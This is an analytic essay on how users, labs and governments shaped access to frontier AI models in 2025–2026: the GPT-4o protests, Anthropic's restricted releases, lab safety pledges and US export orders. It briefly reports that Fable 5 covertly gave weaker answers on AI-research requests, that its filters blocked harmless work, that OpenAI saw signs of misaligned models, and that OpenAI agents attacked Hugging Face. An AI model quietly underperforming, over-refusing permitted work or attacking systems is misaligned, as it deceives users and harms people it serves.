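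The behaviour of later labs also favours the second reading. They seldom copied the long wait but did adopt the testing. Before a launch, they hired people to attack the model, trained it to refuse harmful requests and published a report on the risks. Selling access through an API made this practical because a lab can tighten the safeguards after launch, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2's published weights.

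OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way in 2020, at first to people on a waiting list, and opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. By the time it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, customers expected to use a new flagship model almost as soon as it was announced, and they paid to do so. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites an estimate that revenue from ChatGPT's mobile app rose 22% on the day of the announcement.

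This expectation made restricting Mythos Preview harder to justify than withholding GPT-2 had been. OpenAI had listed harms that might happen, while Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, and examples that software developers could check. In one, the model had found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD by itself. Anthropic also presented the restriction as a long test before release, saying it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous model and sell Mythos-class models later.

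The restriction may have changed the precedent in turn. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since launched their strongest models with some abilities reserved for vetted users. Customers can now reasonably expect access to a version of the best model, but no longer to all of its abilities.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The best-known case of users changing a lab's decision began on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. Developers could still use them through the API. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records that users filled an online question-and-answer session with complaints, and that on August 8 Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On August 12 he restored it for everyone on a paid plan and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI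 ever retired it.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from those days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in decisions (27.7% against 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the share was 52%. These are correlations in a small sample from 381 accounts, but they suggest that the sudden removal turned private disappointment into a campaign.

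The effect of the protest is hard to separate from OpenAI's concern about revenue. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some customers had left. Altman agreed to restore the model within about a day, too soon for OpenAI to know how much revenue it would lose, so the complaints must have been the first signal. But he restored it only for paying customers and said that usage would determine how long it stayed available. Most likely, OpenAI learned from the protest that it faced a loss it had not expected, and then did enough to avoid it.

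In September 2025, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who used GPT-4o for emotional support therefore had less effective access to it during the conversations they valued most.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. The #keep4o movement responded with its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), accusing the company of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice, while OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months for generally available API models.

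This time the protest was larger, but it failed. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of almost ten posts per account, and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement on schedule, and a month later it also retired three GPT-5.1 models.

OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000 people. The percentage probably understates how much people wanted the model, because free users could not select it. But far fewer customers were likely to leave over GPT-4o in February than in August, when its removal surprised users all at once and many also disliked its replacement.

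Advance notice probably mattered too. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic shut down models in its Claude 3 family, about two months after announcing that it would. About 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, but there was no revolt like the one over GPT-4o. A lab could conclude from these cases that it can withdraw almost any model if it warns users and offers a tolerable replacement.

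GPT-4o was also more than a year old when the protest began, and OpenAI considered GPT-5 the better model. The case is therefore better evidence of how users defend something they already have than of whether they can make a lab release something new.

### Hidden limits on AI research

A protest in June 2026 concerned a new model, Fable 5, and involved very little revenue. The model's 319-page system card disclosed that it would give users weaker answers, without telling them, when they asked for help building frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

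Researchers objected within hours of the launch on June 9. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction appalling. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, some critics were former Anthropic employees or safety experts who usually took the company's side. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to the older Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

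Anthropic probably reversed its decision so quickly mainly to protect its reputation. It had filed confidential papers for its share sale just over a week earlier, and it depends on researchers' trust more than most software companies do. Lost sales can't explain the speed of the reversal unless Anthropic feared that the anger would spread to other customers.

The critics persuaded Anthropic to disclose the restriction, but not to remove it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. The change may have reduced access slightly. Anthropic explained that a visible filter has to be broader than a hidden one because users can probe it for weaknesses, and warned that it might block more harmless requests.

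Howard had already argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that people with full access to a powerful model have an enormous advantage over those limited to a restricted service, and that limiting access in the name of safety would concentrate power in a few companies. In June 2026 he applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, which could use its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepted that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but argued that Anthropic's real mistake was to assume the decision was its own to make. He proposed a publicly and privately funded research group with enough computing power to work at the frontier, because complaints alone would leave the labs in charge.

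### The loosening of Fable's safeguards

Fable 5's ordinary customers complained that its filters blocked too much harmless work. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, lower costs and stronger privacy for businesses, and presented all three changes as responses to customer feedback.

September was a smaller turning point than the cuts in interruptions suggest. Anthropic had already introduced the 85% cut for basic biology and medical questions on August 7, for Fable 5. The cybersecurity cut, about 60% in Claude Code, compares Fable 5.1 with the safeguards just before it, which included a stricter filter added in July. Part of that cut may therefore have reversed a recent tightening. Another part came from a policy change that allowed the public model to look for vulnerabilities.

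Customers did not get everything they wanted. Anthropic still kept exploit writing, professional biology, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs without their source code out of the public version. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards still intervened more often than Opus 5's.

There is some evidence that the filters were costing Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Fable's share of what companies spent with Anthropic had also stopped growing by late August, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026).

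But price is a better explanation for Fable's slow sales. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much. Sol made up 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI, about four times Fable 5's share at Anthropic. Ramp's economist did not mention refusals and concluded that Fable's extra ability was not worth the money to most companies. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that 43.8% of American businesses paid Anthropic in August, slightly more than in July, so businesses were not abandoning the company as a whole.

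Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% on the same day it loosened the filters, so later sales figures can't separate the two effects. The timing suggests that complaints affected how soon Anthropic loosened the filters more than whether it did. In June the company had already told Axios it was starting cautiously and would improve the safeguards over time. It also needed a better filter before it could safely relax the old one. For biology, its staff spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and testing the result. Customers gave Anthropic a strong reason to do this work soon, but they could not have gotten the same result from a lab that couldn't tell harmless questions from dangerous ones.

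### Pressure to hold models back

Public opinion also supports limits on AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In another survey that autumn, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. Both surveys predate the restricted releases of 2026 and covered rules and development, not access to models. Someone who wants AI to progress more slowly may still want to use the best model that exists.

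Campaigners have mostly tried to stop development too. In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but the leading labs did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

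Some proposals in Congress would restrict the release of AI systems. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

A campaign's effect on broad access depends heavily on whether it stops labs from training new models or from releasing them. If every lab stopped training, the public would gradually catch up with the labs' staff, because the labs would have nothing newer to keep for themselves. If labs could keep training and using new models but not release them, the gap between what their staff and the public can use would grow every month.

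Worried citizens have less direct influence on a lab than annoyed customers. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still pay for ChatGPT, without costing the lab any revenue. Public worry affects labs mainly when politicians act on it or when a lab's own staff share it.

Staff are much harder to ignore, because they are difficult to replace and know about models the public has never seen. In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed a public letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and signatories had to prove where they worked. Wu notes that one of them, a member of OpenAI's technical staff known online as Roon, had written in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. OpenAI kept selling access to it for another three months. By November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether the labs should release their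 strongest internal models at all. Employees who oppose a release don't necessarily oppose using the model at work, so their pressure can widen the gap in access between insiders and the public.

### Why an unreleased model escapes protest

Public pressure for access works best when people know that a model exists, have used it, are numerous or valuable to the lab, and can take their money elsewhere. The cases met these conditions to different degrees.

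| Case | Had outsiders used the model? | Who wanted access? | Could they leave? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Yes, for over a year | Many subscribers | Yes, but no rival sold GPT-4o | Back within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Yes | About 0.1% of users each day | Yes, but no rival sold GPT-4o | Retired on schedule |
| Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | Only chosen organisations | Organisations with software to protect | Yes, to GPT-5.5 from late April | More partners, then a public model of the same class |
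| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Yes, for a day | A few influential researchers | Yes | Limits made visible but not lifted |
| Fable 5's filters, August and September 2026 | Yes | Paying businesses and developers | Yes, and many already used other labs | Fewer mistaken refusals |
| Model 2, August 2026 | No | No existing users | They had nothing to cancel | No plan to release it |

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, when dissatisfied customers go elsewhere, and voice, when they stay and complain. Lai argues that GPT-4o's users protested so loudly because they had no real option to exit, since they believed that their companion existed only in that model, on OpenAI's machines. In Wu's larger collection, only 2.3% of the posts with interpretable text were mainly about alternatives. People who cannot replace a model therefore have the most reason to complain, but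 those who can are a greater threat to a lab. A protest is probably strongest when it includes both groups, as it did in August 2025, when some users pleaded for GPT-4o and others cancelled their subscriptions.

Mythos Preview shows that people can want a model they have never used. Anthropic had described its abilities in detail and given well-known companies access, so others could see what they were missing and lobbied for access too. Ordinary users had much less information about what they were missing.

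The reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o help to explain why. Wu counted 37,269 instances of these reasons and sorted them into categories. About 48% concerned the user's own experience: trust in the model, its way of answering, or a history of working with it. Another 17% were claims that no other model was as good, which are hard to make without having used GPT-4o. Only about a third appealed to users' rights or the public interest, and only those arguments would apply equally to a model that no outsider had used.

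Model 2 had no such users to defend it. No company had built software on it, no student had studied with it, and nobody could compare its answers with Fable's. Customers who learned of it in August could demand a release on principle, but they could not say which of their own tasks it would do better. If Anthropic had not disclosed the model, they could not have asked for it. A lab that wants to avoid pressure to release a model therefore has a reason to say nothing about it, unless a law requires disclosure or its own staff reveal the model.

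## Voluntary commitments to release or hold back

Customers can't demand a model they don't know exists, but a lab could promise in advance to sell whatever it builds. None of the leading labs' main public commitments goes that far. The labs describe a goal for access, while their commitments to caution have often named a test, a threshold or an action they would take, though they can rewrite those promises too.

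### What the labs have promised

OpenAI's earliest language about access was its most generous. Fortune (2026) found in the company's filings that in 2016 and 2017 it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to using any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all", defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is not a promise of access, because a patient can benefit from a drug that such a system discovers without ever using the system.

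Altman (2026) came closer to a commitment to release in April, when he wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI's goal was to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He named no model, deadline or price, and he said he could imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". OpenAI could therefore keep its best model in-house for a year without clearly violating these principles.

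The Charter is more specific about caution. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Keeping this promise would remove one source of competitive pressure on labs to release, but OpenAI decides whether another project qualifies. The campaign group Not For Private Gain found that the clause survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The clause was still in the Charter in June 2026, although Altman's April principles do not include it.

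Labs have also jointly promised to be cautious. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that people inside and outside each company would test its new models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company set its own levels, and nobody had the authority to declare a breach.

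On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*), but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

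Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

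One way to compare these promises is to ask what a lab would have to do to break each of them.

| Promise | Subject | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: benefit for all | Benefits | Very little, short of openly harmful use |
| OpenAI's Charter: stop and assist | Caution | Racing a project that OpenAI itself accepts is safe and close to AGI |
| Altman's principles, 2026 | Access | No single decision |
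| White House commitments, 2023 | Caution | Releasing a major new model without testing it |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Caution | Releasing a model above the company's own risk limit |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Caution | Having no outside auditor or board committee |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Caution | Hiding a serious incident; on testing, hard to say |

Promises of caution are generally more specific than promises of access, though some, such as those in the Paris Call, are vague. Labs make some precise promises about access, such as OpenAI's notice periods for API models, but these cover only models already on sale.

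### When a voluntary promise holds

Suppose a lab has promised not to sell a certain kind of model until outsiders have tested it. Breaking the promise brings a one-time gain, G, from the customers it wins by selling early. Afterwards the lab loses an amount L in every period, because customers, staff or other labs trust it less. The lab gives the next period a weight d, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. Its future losses are then worth

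dL + d²L + d³L + … = d/(1 − d) × L

and the lab keeps its promise only if G is no larger than this sum. With G = 30 and L = 5, d/(1 − d) must be at least 6, so d must be at least 0.86. A lab with d = 0.9 values its future losses at 45 and keeps the promise. A lab with d = 0.8 values them at 20 and breaks it.

Secrecy makes the condition harder to meet. If outsiders have only a 50% chance of discovering the breach, the expected loss is half as large.

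| Chance of discovery | Lowest d at which the lab keeps its promise |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.92 |
| 25% | 0.96 |

A short race has a similar effect, because d depends on both the lab's patience and the chance that there will be another period to compete in. If a lab's patience alone would give d = 0.95, but the race has a 10% chance of ending in each period, perhaps because one company gains a permanent lead, d falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is just too low to sustain the promise. If the labs know exactly when the race will end, the promise is weaker still, since nobody can punish a breach in the last period. Each lab then expects the others to break the promise at the end, so it has no reason to keep it in the period before, and so on back to the start.

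Qi's release-timing model gives a compatible result. Promises have no effect unless others can observe and punish a breach, and they hold more easily among patient firms that gain little from releasing first. However, the model assumes that a credible promise makes early release impossible. The repeated-game condition helps explain where that credibility could come from.

It also shows why promises of access would be hard to police. A lab that had promised to release every model could break its word by never mentioning one, as Anthropic could have done with Model 2. When a lab sells an untested model, outsiders at least have the model as evidence.

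The loss L could come from researchers as well as customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a reputation for carelessness could hurt a company even if its sales held up.

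### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Besides keeping or breaking a promise, a lab can openly withdraw it, as Anthropic did on February 24, 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0.

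Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was that a pause by one company could backfire. It argued that if others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

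The argument is plausible for training, because a lab that stops improving its models while its rivals continue will soon have little influence over how the industry behaves. It is weaker for release, because a lab can hold a model back from sale and still keep up its research for a while. It also supports a conditional pledge better than it supports having no pledge. Anthropic seems to have moved toward a conditional pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and under the policy a company in the lead is still expected to delay a dangerous model.

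Anthropic relies largely on disclosure in place of the pledge, publishing risk reports and a roadmap of its safety work. Since April 29, the trust that chooses most of its board can request an outside review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes. Outsiders can use the reports to criticise a decision, but the reports don't oblige the company to pause.

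Mowshowitz, the blogger known as thezvi, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but still preferred an open retreat to a silent breach later. Customers barely reacted, and Anthropic's sales kept growing fast that spring. A pledge that a lab can rewrite binds it less when the penalty for rewriting is smaller. If a lab loses 2 per period for openly withdrawing a promise, instead of 5, then with G = 30 it keeps the promise only if d is at least 0.94.

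Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, which Qi calls a "direct empirical confirmation" that promises of restraint unravel under competition. But Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview six weeks later, so dropping the pledge did not end its restraint.

### OpenAI's promises under pressure

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company in federal court in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding commitment to be an open non-profit. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI from changing its structure while the case continued, but offered an early trial on the central claims. A donor who wins such a case may recover money or change who controls the charity, but the judgment would not give customers the right to use a model, because none of the disputed promises was made to them.

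OpenAI's promise of caution had a more direct test in August 2026, when the company, which still had a formal danger threshold, paused some model work and slowed the release of Astra. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge, carried on. Days before OpenAI's pause, it had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

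The threshold may not fully explain the pause. OpenAI had found signs that its unreleased models were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also rewriting the rules that contained the threshold, most of which dated from 2023.

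OpenAI's newer requirements are stricter about process. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI requires a review before internal deployment, which affects the gap between internal and public access because a model that fails is unavailable to most employees as well as to customers. But OpenAI can still keep a model in-house after it passes every review, since the company has not promised to release models that it finds safe.

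### The 2026 proposals for common limits

A lab that can't risk slowing down alone may agree to slow down with others. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He predicted that in six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

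Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman backed the call and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. In the repeated game, evaluators raise the chance that a broken promise is discovered. If they raised it from 50% to nearly 100%, the lowest d at which a promise holds would fall from 0.92 to about 0.86.

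In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development completely. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure on which labs could base a limit. The measure, log-perplexity, shows how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

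Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at around 0.76. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Labs would therefore promise not to cross an agreed score until they could monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

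Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being built almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later training. A lab could respect a limit on perplexity and still make its models far more powerful. Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, because labs divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Pachocki acknowledged these problems and wanted to use other measurements as well. Microsoft, which had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens, soon published a score of 0.819 for its own model that can be compared with OpenAI's.

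The proposal is far from a working agreement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported that he also did not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it. Anthropic was even more careful in its prospectus, where false statements can lead to lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes it telling investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

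### Whether rivalry would survive a joint slowdown

The effect on access depends on whether the labs agree to slow development or delay releases. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical case, that a lab's best model improves by 4 hours of work a month and the public gets each model three months late. The public's model is then 12 hours behind the lab's best. If the labs halve the speed of progress and keep the three-month delay, the gap shrinks to 6 hours. If they maintain the speed but wait six months before each release, it grows to 24 hours.

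Amodei and Pachocki both proposed limits on development. Musk's response was closer to a limit on release. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Limiting release would be much worse for everyone outside the labs, but easier for a lab to accept because it could keep using the models itself.

Competition would probably still push labs to release their models under a limit on development. Several labs would soon have models close to the limit, so a lab that withheld its model would lose customers to competitors selling similar ones. Being first to release might even be worth more than it is now, because the better models that erode a lead in the market would arrive more slowly.

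A joint promise to delay releases would suppress competition, at least among the labs that kept it. Each lab would be tempted to sell early while the others waited, and the temptation would grow as the unreleased models improved. Labs outside the agreement would add to the pressure to release. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, so a much longer delay would send customers to open-weight models.

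Open developers would also catch up if the leaders slowed their research. If the leaders worked at half speed, open developers working at full speed would gain half a month on them each month and close a four-month lag in eight months, though they might take longer because they learn partly from the leaders' models. Amodei wants to use chip export controls and measures against unauthorised distillation to keep China from overtaking the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would make it safer for American labs to slow down but would also weaken the open-weight competitors that limit what those labs can withhold.

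### The safety case and competition law

The main argument for a joint slowdown is that safety research needs time that no lab can give it alone. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but that researchers can learn a lot from current models. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. A slowdown would do little for safety if labs spent it preparing products.

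Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who agree to limit what they make or sell can look like a cartel. Customers could pay more for older models, and the leading companies would face less competition from one another. Amodei argued that coordination would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a competition lawyer would worry about rivals protecting that advantage together. Good intentions may not be a defence in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

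In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) challenged the industry's right to regulate itself at all and observed that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A shared limit could protect such a lead, especially if new companies could not afford the required audits.

Supporters can answer part of this by involving the government. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law could set the limits itself, or allow labs to agree on safety tests while forbidding them to discuss prices and release dates. Labs can also act separately, as OpenAI did when it published its scores without waiting for a deal. An agreement covering only safety tests and development limits would preserve most of the competition over access, but a shared release calendar would remove much of it.

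The labs have not always wanted governments to bind them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Washington has not been eager to approve a slowdown either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's idea with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States could not pause because China would not.

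## Governments deciding who may use a model

Labs can't ignore orders from their own government, though they can rewrite their promises and wait out protests. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers. Both companies wanted to sell their models, and recent practice favoured general release, but this didn't keep either model generally available.

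Government restrictions also weaken the competitive pressure to release a model. A lab that chooses to withhold a model loses customers to rivals that offer a similar one. If the government restricts several leading labs at once, none of them can win many customers from the others. In the last days of June, the public could buy neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. The strongest competitors outside the US government's direct control at the time were Chinese developers of open-weight models.

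### The executive order of June 2

By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily agreed to let CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, test their unreleased models. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but had no permanent legal standing.

Mythos Preview's hacking abilities led officials to consider mandatory review, which an early draft of an executive order would have required. President Trump was due to sign a later draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The rejected draft gave the government 90 days with each model. The order Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30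 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a three-step process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) first uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, the developer can release the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

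The 30-day limit covers only the time before trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access, so a lab could follow the process exactly and still leave ordinary customers waiting for months.

Officials who help choose the partners can also influence which companies get ahead. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict at the time. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

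### The export-control order

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model with fewer safeguards. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the letter as barring access to both "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, whereas most limits on release leave a lab's staff free to use the model.

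The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, though the order was aimed at foreigners. Checking location would not have helped, because the order barred an Indian student in Boston but not an American living in Berlin. Some companies had also built Fable 5 into their own software, so their foreign employees and customers could reach the model without logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that such indirect use could also break the rules. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on sale.

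The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and considered the weakness narrow. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if every lab had to recall a model over such a finding (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic's later tests supported this account, showing that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same security work that the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5.

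The government did not publish the letter or a detailed defence of it. An export lawyer defended it in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that if officials feared that foreigners could gain dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and examine the evidence afterwards. That argument justifies a suspension of a few days better than one of 18 days. It also doesn't explain why other models that could do the same work remained available.

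Some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, couldn't tell whether it was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order after its own.

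Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its models as dangerous in public. If other labs draw the same conclusion, they may say less about the dangers they find.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's main power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. According to Just Security, a legal publication, the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. One of the letter's two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), was section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which concerns emerging and foundational technologies.

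Export rules are difficult to apply to Fable 5 because customers receive only its answers, never its weights. The rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export", but they have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of restricted technology.

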